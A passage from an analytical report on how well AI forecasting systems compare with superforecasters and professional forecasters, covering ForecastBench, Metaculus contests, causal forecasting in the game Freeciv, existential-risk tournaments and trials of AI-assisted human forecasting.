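Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the announcement, objected that the institute was comparing constantly improving AI systems with human performance measured two years earlier. The people had also worked largely alone and hardly revised their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and keep updating. The benchmark does leave this out, and the original tournament's experiments showed that teamwork improves accuracy. But the median of 39 forecasts already cancels many individual errors, and AI systems also submit only one forecast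 for each market question. The comparison is therefore fairly even for one-off forecasts, but it doesn't show whether AI would match a team that follows a crisis for months.

The baseline's age matters mostly because of the long chain of adjustments, a weakness the institute acknowledged in its announcement. The institute promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026, but by early December no results appeared to be public. Good Judgment expects that the baseline from another one-off round would also become outdated. It would prefer a continuing contest with updates, longer time horizons and questions from real decision-makers.

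A separate objection is that, with many AI systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually pass the human score by chance. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a member of the institute's own expert panel making this point. If twenty slightly inferior systems each had an independent 10% chance of appearing level, the chance that at least one did would be 88%. This is a good reason to distrust the top system's exact position, but it explains the whole result less convincingly, because systems from three separate companies came close at the same time. On dataset questions alone, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters in July's preliminary rankings, although some came from the same developer, and entries that answer the same questions share some of the same luck. The institute removes some flukes by waiting 50 days before it adds a system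 to the main leaderboard.

Good Judgment also says that language models have not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it calls the sample small and gives no figures. Its other evidence is a Financial Times test of forecasts for past US interest-rate decisions. Good Judgment says the AI system relied heavily on market prices and matched the market, while superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, when the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but an overconfident forecaster would also have scored well on that meeting.

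### Improving on the market price

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, August 2026) examined 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions from ForecastBench to estimate how much forecasters had added to the market prices they were shown. Dominus is a pseudonym, so nobody can check the author for conflicts of interest, but the code is published and anyone can use it to verify the calculations.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
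|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who repeats the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The basic models did barely better than always saying 50% when they weren't given a market price. Seeing the price improved their forecasts enormously, but they would have done better still by copying it. These models use a simple prompt and have no access to news, so a system that can search should depend less on the price. The superforecasters had also seen market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. Either side could therefore have copied the price, so the relevant comparison is how much each side's forecasts beat it. Cassi and the superforecasters improved on the price by similar amounts.

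Dominus then tested 527 entries one by one. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is needed because, among hundreds of forecasters with no real advantage, a few will look skilled by luck. Without it, the p-value was 0.004 for Cassi's lead over the market and 0.017 for the superforecasters' lead.

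The finding that nobody reliably beat the market is weaker than it sounds. The tests drew 2,000 random resamples of each entry's questions, so the smallest p-value they could produce was 0.0005. With 527 entries, a lone winner would have needed a p-value of about 0.0001, so it could not have passed however large its lead. The tests also used the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and a little more accurate than the price the forecasters saw. Some of the 442 entries may have been no worse than the price they were given.

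The uncorrected result for Cassi is probably too favorable, because the institute singled Cassi out for its high place on the leaderboard, which came from largely the same forecasts. Dominus argues that Cassi can be tested on its own because the institute had singled it out three weeks earlier, but the overlap in forecasts weakens that argument. The superforecasters' result does not have this problem, since they were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but it covers only 57 market questions.

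The same analysis explains why the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The published index depends partly on the average difficulty of all the benchmark's market questions, and the newer ones were harder. Anyone who compares a system's August score with the superforecasters' April score will wrongly conclude that the system is well behind.

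ForecastBench therefore shows that a few AI systems can improve on a market price about as much as superforecasters did, and can extrapolate from statistical records at least as well. Officials often need forecasts on questions that have neither a market price nor a statistical record, and Metaculus's contests are more informative about those.

### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus has run forecasting tournaments for bots since 2024, under the name FutureEval since early 2026. In some seasons it also asks Pro Forecasters, whom it picks for their records on the site, to answer a sample of the same questions. Metaculus offers the Pro Forecasters' predictions as a service and promotes its bot contests, so it has a stake in how both groups perform.

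In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to go public. Ten professionals answered 99 of these. They had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, which addresses part of Good Judgment's complaint about ForecastBench. Bots submitted in the last hour and a half, so they may have seen slightly newer information. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that bots could not copy them. It selected the ten bots with the best results on the questions the professionals did not answer. It then combined those bots' forecasts, in most cases by taking the median, and combined the professionals' forecasts in the same way.

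On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score against the professionals is

100 × ln(b/h),

where b is the probability the bots gave to what actually happened and h is the probability the humans gave to it. If the bots said 63% and the humans 70%, the bots score about −10.5. A score of 0 means equal accuracy. This is a version of the logarithmic score.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
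|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

When the professionals gave 50% to an outcome that later happened, the bot team would typically have given it about 41% in the spring of 2025 and just over 49% a year later. The bot team did not improve relative to the professionals over the first four seasons, so nearly all of the change came between mid-2025 and early 2026.

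*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest comparison, in which the bot team scored −0.26 against the professionals, with a p-value of 0.935. This implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either team could be modestly ahead. Metaculus had warned in its spring report against reading such a result as a tie. The professionals answered 99 questions, and measuring the gap to within one point would take about 1,250 if scores varied as much as they did in spring.

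In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. The bots were ahead on questions with a numerical answer and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though each group of questions was small. The professionals also did better against the bots in individual rankings than in team scores. They took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four.

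These results cover only the best bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08, far behind the ten best. The scaffold also matters more than it used to. In early 2025, a bot Metaculus built with one simple prompt won the bot tournament, but by spring 2026 the best bot of that kind came 18th. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that general-purpose models with a standard prompt would not overtake its professionals until mid-2027.

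Models that cannot search do much worse. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, giving them only the text of each question. On recent events, four versions of Claude had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for a constant forecast equal to the share of questions that resolved "yes". Newer versions were no better than older ones. The study included no human forecasters, but it suggests that offline chatbots are much less accurate than Cassi or the leading Metaculus bots.

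### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest in which people and bots compete on one leaderboard. In July 2026, forecasters on the site put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15%, but a bot won on 5 September. Its developer, Jeffrey Liang, told reporters that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The Hindustan Times reported that AI systems also came second and fifth, while people came third and fourth.

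The Cup has hundreds of entrants but only about fifty questions a season. If scores varied from question to question as much as they did in the spring team contest, an average over fifty questions would have a margin of error of about five points. That is larger than the difference between the bot team and the professionals in either 2026 season. First place takes both skill and luck, so a second Cup on different questions could easily have another winner. Astral Codex Ten found signs of this halfway through the summer. Only two of the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and one bot that had done well in spring had dropped to 40th.

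The number of bots near the top is better evidence than the win itself. Humans took the first two places in spring, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup on 20 August. He is a forecaster who works with Preseen, so he has a stake in the result, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. The count slightly overstates the evidence, because bots built on the same few models tend to be right and wrong together.

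The Cup also gives forecasters points for being close to the answer for as long as possible. This rewards more than judgement, because it helps a program that can answer every question on the first day and revise its forecasts whenever news breaks. The people who enter are also not necessarily the best forecasters in the world. The result is good evidence that leading bots can compete with strong human forecasters over a few months, but it provides little evidence about whether they are better than the best humans.

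### Trading profits

According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Preseen co-founder Theo Summer used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. At that rate, his money would have doubled about every two weeks. The Hindustan Times puts the total at $1.94 million and reports that it was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

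Someone could turn $35 into $1.94 million without any skill. If every bet were fair, the best possible chance of doing so would be about 1 in 55,000, so up to about 18 in a million people who kept gambling for that prize would win it. Prediction markets have millions of users, but few bet that aggressively, so pure luck is not the most likely explanation. However, newspapers report the sixth-best return and not the people whose bots lost their $35. Even if the skill is real, the record will exaggerate it because it was chosen for being extreme.

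Speed may explain much of the rest. A good human forecaster might need several hours to find a mispriced market and work out a better probability, and could then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrected. An AI system can do this in hundreds of markets a week. Summer's return is evidence that his system found many mispriced markets before other people did. That requires less skill than beating the best human forecasters on the same questions. Summer told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't multiply his money as much again, because his AI had already taken the easy profits and now had competitors.

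Profit also measures something different from average accuracy. A trader can ignore 95 markets out of 100 and bet only on the five where the price looks wrong, while a tournament forecaster falls behind by skipping questions and an adviser has to answer what the client asks. Preseen did not finish in the top five of the summer Cup. FutureSearch, whose bot came fifth, had made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi. This is a respectable return for one summer, but it would take years of such results to separate skill from luck. Both companies sell forecasts, and most of the stories about profits come from their founders.

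### How much to claim

In November 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* said that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, and cited ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup. It is reasonable to say that a handful of specialised systems equal top humans on questions that resolve within months, if "equal" allows a difference of a few points either way. "Beat" is too strong, because the Cup had few questions and an open field, Cassi's lead on ForecastBench is within the margin of error, and four professionals finished above every bot in Metaculus's summer contest.

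An AI system that roughly matches the best human forecasters may be good enough for someone who wants to use its forecasts. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, so a government department that could afford three a year could ask an AI system hundreds of questions instead.

It is not yet clear whether AI will become much more accurate than human forecasters. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. They think much of the remaining error is due to chance in the events themselves. Everything measured so far is consistent with their view, but also with AI being near human level now and going on to surpass it. Astral Codex Ten expects the answer to be fairly clear by the summer of 2027 and decisive a year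 later.

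## Whether forecasting skill extends to catastrophic risks

AI systems have roughly matched superforecasters on questions that resolve within months, most of them about fairly ordinary events. People trying to prevent catastrophes need answers to different kinds of questions, such as whether compulsory screening of DNA orders would lower the chance of an engineered pandemic before 2050. The event is rare, the question is about the effect of an action, the deadline is decades away, and the answer depends partly on how fast AI improves. Each of these features makes forecasting harder or makes it harder to tell who forecasts well.

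### Rare events

Errors about small probabilities barely change a forecaster's Brier score, so two forecasters could tie on a benchmark that uses it and still give opposite advice about a rare disaster. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million, so it is worth taking if the chance of that loss is above 1%. The true chance is 2%, but a forecaster says 0.5%. An official who trusts the forecast skips the precaution, saving $1 million but accepting an expected loss of $2 million. The error adds only (0.02 − 0.005)² = 0.000225 to the forecaster's expected Brier score, about a seventy-fifth of the 0.017 gap that once separated the best AI systems from superforecasters on ForecastBench.

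Separating them would take a lot more questions. Suppose the questions are about independent events that each have a 2% chance, and one forecaster always says 2% while the other always says 0.5%. The first gets the better Brier score only if more than 1.25% of the events happen, because 1.25% is the midpoint of the two forecasts. On 100 questions that means at least two events. There is a 40% chance of fewer, in which case the worse forecaster gets the better score.

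With 350 questions, an observer who knew that one of the two forecasters was right could choose between them fairly reliably. She would expect seven events if the true rate were 2% and about two if it were 0.5%. If she chose 2% whenever five or more events happened, she would be wrong about 3% of the time when the true rate was 0.5% and about 17% of the time when it was 2%. Showing that the first forecaster has the better average Brier score, without assuming that either is right, would take about 2,700 questions at the usual level of confidence.

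If each question covers one year's chance of a global catastrophe, 350 questions would take 350 years to resolve. Asking about many countries in the same year only partly helps, because one war or pandemic would hit many of them at once. Researchers can instead test forecasters on events that are rare in any one country but happen more often worldwide, such as currency collapses. Doing well would show that a forecaster handles small probabilities sensibly, but not that it knows much about pandemics.

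People's estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity and also surveyed the public. One reader of its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noticed that the public's estimates of extinction were about a million times lower when the survey asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants, who had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a fourfold shift would be enough to move an estimate from 0.5% to 2%.

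### Conditional and causal questions

A conditional forecast can be accurate and still mislead someone who is deciding what to do. Suppose a dangerous flu virus appears abroad in one year out of ten. A health ministry closes the borders in 80% of those years, and in 5% of other years for unrelated reasons. When the virus is about, a severe epidemic follows half the time if the borders are open and 30% of the time if they are closed. Without the virus there is no epidemic. (All the numbers are invented.)

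The ministry closes the borders mostly because the virus has appeared, so a severe epidemic is more likely in years when it closes them (19%) than in years when it leaves them open (1%). Both conditional forecasts are correct, but they make closure look harmful when it actually reduces the risk. If the ministry never closed the borders, the yearly chance of a severe epidemic would be 5%, and if it always closed them, 3%. Statisticians write the conditional forecast as P(epidemic | closure), which is 19%, and the causal one as P(epidemic | do(closure)), which is 3%. The "do" means that someone imposes the closure whatever else is happening.

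Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them around late 2025. The systems didn't seem to fully understand what a condition meant. This account is second-hand and gives no figures, and the systems have improved since. The researchers expected conditional forecasting to get better gradually. A year later, they still thought AI was worse at it than the top superforecasters, and they would not guess whether it was better than an average smart person.

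A forecaster can estimate a causal effect from conditional forecasts by comparing cases that share the same background factors. In the flu example, a forecaster who first asks whether the virus has appeared can compare 30% with 50% and see that closure helps. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person but manageable for an AI system. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method also depends on including the right factors. If the list omits the virus, closure may still look dangerous even after the system compares a thousand combinations of other factors.

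### Rewinding a strategy game

Nobody can score a causal forecast directly in the real world, because if a government closes its borders, we can't observe what would have happened had it left them open. In a computer game, researchers can load a saved position, change one thing and play on. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) did this in *ForecastBench-Sim* with Freeciv, a free game modelled on Civilization in which rival nations build cities, develop technology, trade and fight. They stopped each game at turn 60, gave the forecasters a written report on every nation, and asked about the state of the game 30 to 210 turns later.

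In two pilots, Lee and colleagues either made a nation a republic or gave it 500 gold. All nine models forecast the altered game better when they knew about the change, by 0.013 to 0.062 on average. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 without any condition and 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing, so conditional wording alone did not hurt its forecasts. With the real change to a republic, its score was 0.360, much worse than answering 50% to everything. This result is hard to reconcile with the gains in the main pilots, and Lee and colleagues describe the causal part of their work as a demonstration.

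A larger test followed in October. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, used 475 Freeciv worlds, eleven models and eleven kinds of change, including edits to a nation's treasury and its attitude to its neighbours. They compared each altered game with an unaltered rerun. They also asked the models about placebo edits, changes too trivial or irrelevant to matter. The score for the size of an effect was

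1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the actual effects).

If an edit raises a nation's income by 100 and a model predicts 300, the model scores 1 − 200/100 = −1. Predicting no effect scores 0. In the main setting, all eleven models scored below 0, so they would have done better by predicting no effect every time. They were mostly better than chance at predicting whether a quantity would go up or down.

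| | Ordinary forecasts of quantities | Direction of an effect | Size of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 0.23 | −0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.13 |

Zero in each column is the score of a simple baseline, such as extending the current trend. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at ordinary forecasts but among the weaker ones on direction, so a good record on ordinary questions did not show which models were good at causal reasoning. The models also changed their forecasts about as much for placebo edits as for real ones. They seem to have treated anything mentioned in the question as relevant.

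Luck made a perfect score impossible, because the same edit can lead to different outcomes, but it does not explain scores below 0. Missing knowledge seems to explain more. With a manual of the game's rules and of patterns from other games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13 for size, up from −0.60 without it (last row of the table). No one has such a manual for how a government would react to a blockade. Li and colleagues call current models "competent trend extrapolators but weak causal simulators".

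Four of the models also advised an AI player. The player did slightly worse with advice from Kimi K3 than it would have by reviewing its own plans, while advice from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol helped. Yet Kimi K3 was the best of the three at ordinary forecasts. This result is only suggestive because the test covered just four advisers and 36 worlds.

Models might do better in a field they know well. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five of the newest models to predict how much a proposed change to a machine learning program would raise or lower the program's score, then ran the experiments. On 269 usable ideas, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time. The actual results explained about half of the variation in its predictions.

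By Bansal and colleagues' fitted lines, when Claude Opus 5.5 predicted a change of a given size, the actual change averaged about 80% of it. For the other four models, it averaged between 60% and 75%. By this measure, the models overstated the effects of changes here too, though by much less than in Freeciv. Bansal and colleagues conclude instead that all five models underestimate large changes. When a change turned out to be large, the models had usually predicted a smaller one, but any forecaster with incomplete information should do that, for the same reason that a sensible forecast of tomorrow's temperature is less extreme than the hottest days. Starting from the predicted change is more useful to someone using the predictions than starting from the actual one.

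### When growth suddenly stops

Epidemics and financial bubbles grow faster and faster until the trend breaks. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models made worse long-range forecasts of such trends.

They compared up to 30 models per test, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, and measured capability with an index that combines many standard benchmarks. For each future value, a model gave five numbers instead of a single probability. One was a number that, by its estimate, the outcome had a 10% chance of falling below, and another was a number the outcome had a 10% chance of exceeding. They scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible yes-or-no question about the value, such as whether there will be more than 100 cases or more than 200.

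The table shows the rank correlation between capability and accuracy. A positive number means that more capable models tended to forecast better.

| Series | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Freeciv, 30 turns ahead | +0.67 |
| Freeciv, 210 turns ahead | −0.42 |
| US measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| US measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| US house prices, 36 months on from 2005 | −0.67 |
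| Hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Simulated steady growth, then a fall | +0.61 |

In the simulations, more capable models did worse than weaker ones only when growth had been accelerating before a sudden fall, because they detected the pattern sooner and extended it further. They still did better when the earlier growth was steady. One model, forecasting prices in Brazil in the late 1980s, wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them. Its forecast nevertheless followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

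A yes-or-no score can completely fail to capture differences in how models forecast extreme outcomes. Suppose two models give the same high probability that an epidemic will exceed 1,000 cases a day, and it reaches 2,000. They get the same Brier score, even if one gave a 10% chance of more than 5,000 and the other a 10% chance of more than 5 million. When Merrill and colleagues converted the models' Freeciv forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts, the more capable models scored better. Most published comparisons of AI forecasters, including ForecastBench, use yes-or-no questions.

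The finding is limited because most of the tests on real data gave the models only unlabelled numbers, with no news or search, which is very different from how a specialised forecasting system works. Telling the models the country and the date reversed the result for COVID-19, from −0.49 to +0.39. This information may have helped them apply general knowledge about epidemics, or they may have recalled what happened from their training data. Recall can't fully explain the change, because naming the country made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models nearly always identified the crisis when the researchers asked about it directly.

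Merrill and colleagues also chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because they were known to have broken from their earlier trends. The measles test is more convincing because it covers 35 years of ordinary seasons, including mild ones. Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no such effect. The results also depend on how forecasts are scored. If 1,000 people fall ill, a forecast of 100,000 is scored as a hundred times worse than a forecast of 10, though both are wrong by a factor of a hundred.

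The models also missed disasters, which an official worried about catastrophe may consider worse than false alarms from forecasts that are too high. In Freeciv, nations often lose most of their money in a war or a collapse. Lee and colleagues report that at the longest horizons, about half of the outcomes for a nation's treasury were below a level that the models had given only a 10% chance of it falling below.

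### Decades ahead

Forecasts about 2050 can't be scored until then, so the obvious way to find out who is good at long-range forecasting is to check old forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?*, Open Philanthropy reviewed past attempts to forecast at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge, and few included the forecaster's level of confidence. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if a government stops collecting the statistic it refers to.

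A rare exception is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and well-informed generalists to estimate the chances that various countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. Specialists were more accurate than generalists about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Everyone's accuracy declined as the forecasts looked further ahead, and it declined faster for borders than for nuclear weapons.

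So some people could say something useful about events 25 years away. The study deliberately made this easier by choosing things that change slowly, with between 5% and 25% of cases changing over 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues list other weaknesses, such as small samples, a flawed probability scale and little time for the forecasters to think, and they were surprised to find anything worth publishing.

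They also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, but it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. A forecasting record that looks good because a catastrophe did not happen is therefore weak evidence about the chance of one.

One part of long-range forecasting can be checked without waiting. If an event has a constant chance f of happening each year, its chance of happening at least once in T years is

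1 − (1 − f)^T.

A 1% yearly chance of nuclear war compounds to 63% over a century. People often get this wrong, either by adding up the yearly chances to reach 100% or by staying near 1% because the danger feels the same in every period. The second mistake is worse for anyone deciding whether a shelter or a treaty is worth its cost. An AI system can do this calculation perfectly, but the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the 1% estimate.

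Tetlock studied people, and there is no equivalent study of AI. One proposal is to train a model only on data from before a date decades ago and ask it to forecast the decades that followed. Developers would have to keep all later information out of the training data, and leaks of later information have already spoiled tests that covered only a few months. In the strategy game Freeciv, the average Brier score of nine models worsened from 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for forecasts 210 turns ahead, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. One would expect accuracy to decline over longer horizons, though a game turn is not equivalent to a year.

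### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament was the largest attempt so far to forecast catastrophes directly. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, most of them specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%.

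*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gap was widest on AI. Superforecasters gave AI only a 0.38% chance of causing extinction. Participants had four months to discuss their reasons and could earn money for persuading one another, yet neither side changed the other's views much. Several participants later blamed the format, in which replies to a comment could take a week.

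The two groups were not neutral samples of expert and general opinion. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who signed up and stayed may have been unusually worried about these risks. That might explain why they disagreed with the superforecasters, but it doesn't show which group was right.

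The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-range risk. The comparison uses the 38 of the 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. Experts on their own subjects and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. One hope had been that the short-range questions would show whom to believe about long-range risk, but the results gave no reason to raise or lower an estimate of the risk of extinction.

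### Forecasting AI itself

On AI, both groups had been too cautious. They gave the following probabilities to results that AI systems went on to achieve.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

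Both groups overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to be removing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they were.

Forecasters can defend these misses as a single piece of bad luck. The four AI results were not independent, since one burst of progress in language models could produce them all. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. With the strongest possible link between them, the chance would be 2.3%, the same as for the least likely result alone. On this account, forecasters made one mistake, about the speed of AI progress after 2022, and should do better once they correct it.

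The other explanation is that their method doesn't suit AI. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which works badly when each year's systems are unlike the last. People who reasoned from a general theory, such as that models improve regularly with more computing power, may have done better on AI, although reasoning this way produces poor forecasts in other fields.

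We can tell these explanations apart by checking whether forecasters keep erring in the same direction after they notice their errors. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters, collects this kind of evidence. In February 2026 it published forecasts of when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Good Judgment reports that the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Superforecasters had previously expected slower progress than the experts did, but now they expected faster progress, which suggests that they had learned something. Even so, several AI systems had roughly matched that score by July, though none had clearly beaten it, so 2028 could still be about right.

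Astral Codex Ten gives a more dramatic example. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year at 5%. The Millennium Problems are famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September, OpenAI announced a result on one of them, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. At the start of October this was still the company's claim, and the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. It is too early to count the forecast as a miss, and a single 5% event would be only weak evidence that the forecasters were wrong.

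Superforecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks, which weakens the case for relying on their forecasts about AI. But this error does not show that their extinction estimates are too low or that the experts' figure is right. In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 shorter-range indicators. They disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the world.

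AI forecasters could have the same weakness, since they too underestimated AI progress. The researchers who spoke to Astral Codex Ten said that telling an AI forecaster to assume advanced AI is coming soon does not fix the problem. The forecaster raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what would follow from the assumption. A grant-maker would learn little from such answers about which safety policy would work best if progress is fast.

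### A risk and its safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* comes closest to what a policymaker needs, because it covers both a danger and measures that might reduce it. The participants were 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell back to 0.4% if, in addition, screening of DNA orders was compulsory and AI models had strong protections.

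A government can use these figures directly in the cost-loss rule. Cutting the yearly chance from 1.5% to 0.4% would save at least 1,100 lives a year on average, which the government can compare with the cost of screening. The study also shows how a conditional forecast can be useful when a forecast of timing is wrong. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists before 2030, but a test found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Anyone who trusted the participants' conditional forecasts could then raise the estimated yearly chance from 0.3% to 1.5% without a new survey.

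The estimates are still opinions about events with almost no precedent. The fall to 0.4% is useful only as a forecast of what screening would cause, and the participants could not compare the same world with and without screening. The outcome also won't show soon whether the estimates are right, because even if the risk is exactly 1.5% a year, there is an even chance that no such epidemic will occur in the next 46 years.

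## Whether advice from AI systems improves human judgement

An official who asks an AI system about the risk of an engineered epidemic already has her own view. She may adopt the system's figure, ignore it or choose a number in between, so her accuracy with the system can differ a lot from the system's accuracy alone. In experiments, some people using an AI assistant have forecast nearly as well as a prediction market, while others have done worse than if they had always answered 50%.

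### A trial from 2023

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 adults to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead. One was the number of commercial flights in operation worldwide on 31 December 2023, and another was how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea that month. Everyone had a chatbot to consult, and the researchers chose at random which kind:

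- GPT-4 Turbo, with instructions to reason like a superforecaster
- the same model, with instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates
- an older and much weaker model, with instructions not to forecast at all (the control group)

People who used the good assistant had an average error 24% lower than the control group's. People who used the deliberately poor one did just as well, with an error 28% lower. The result was surprising because the good assistant's own forecasts were closer to the truth on all six questions. For example, its forecast of migrant arrivals was 20% too high, while the poor assistant's was 471% too high.

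Much of the tie came from a question about Bitcoin's hash rate, the computing power behind the currency. Some people seem to have mistaken it for Bitcoin's price, a much smaller number. Users of the poor assistant typically gave forecasts about 100,000 times higher than the others, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the poor one by 29%. The researchers chose this analysis only after seeing the data, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

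Even then, the bad adviser reduced error by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty made people think harder. Another possible reason is that few people know even roughly how many planes fly in a day. The adviser's figure was 46% too high, but that is much better than a guess ten times too high. If this is the reason, people would gain less from advice on familiar events, where their own guesses are more accurate.

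The trial also did not compare AI help with no help, because the control group had a chatbot too. Schoenegger and colleagues say their data can't rule out that the assistants made people forecast worse than they would have with no chatbot, though they think this unlikely. Some later work, including *Programming Prescience* (Dhawka, Wilson and Head, 2026), describes the trial as showing that people forecast better with AI than alone.

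The poor assistant made individuals more accurate, but it made their combined forecast less accurate when the Bitcoin question was left out. On the other five questions, the median forecast of the people with the poor assistant had an error of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for the control group and 0.11 for the people with the good assistant. When people guess independently, many of their errors cancel out, but an error they all take from the same assistant does not. A ministry whose analysts all consult one system could have this problem. The evidence that the poor assistant hurt the combined forecast is weak, however, because its group had the best median when all six questions were included.

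### How people use newer models

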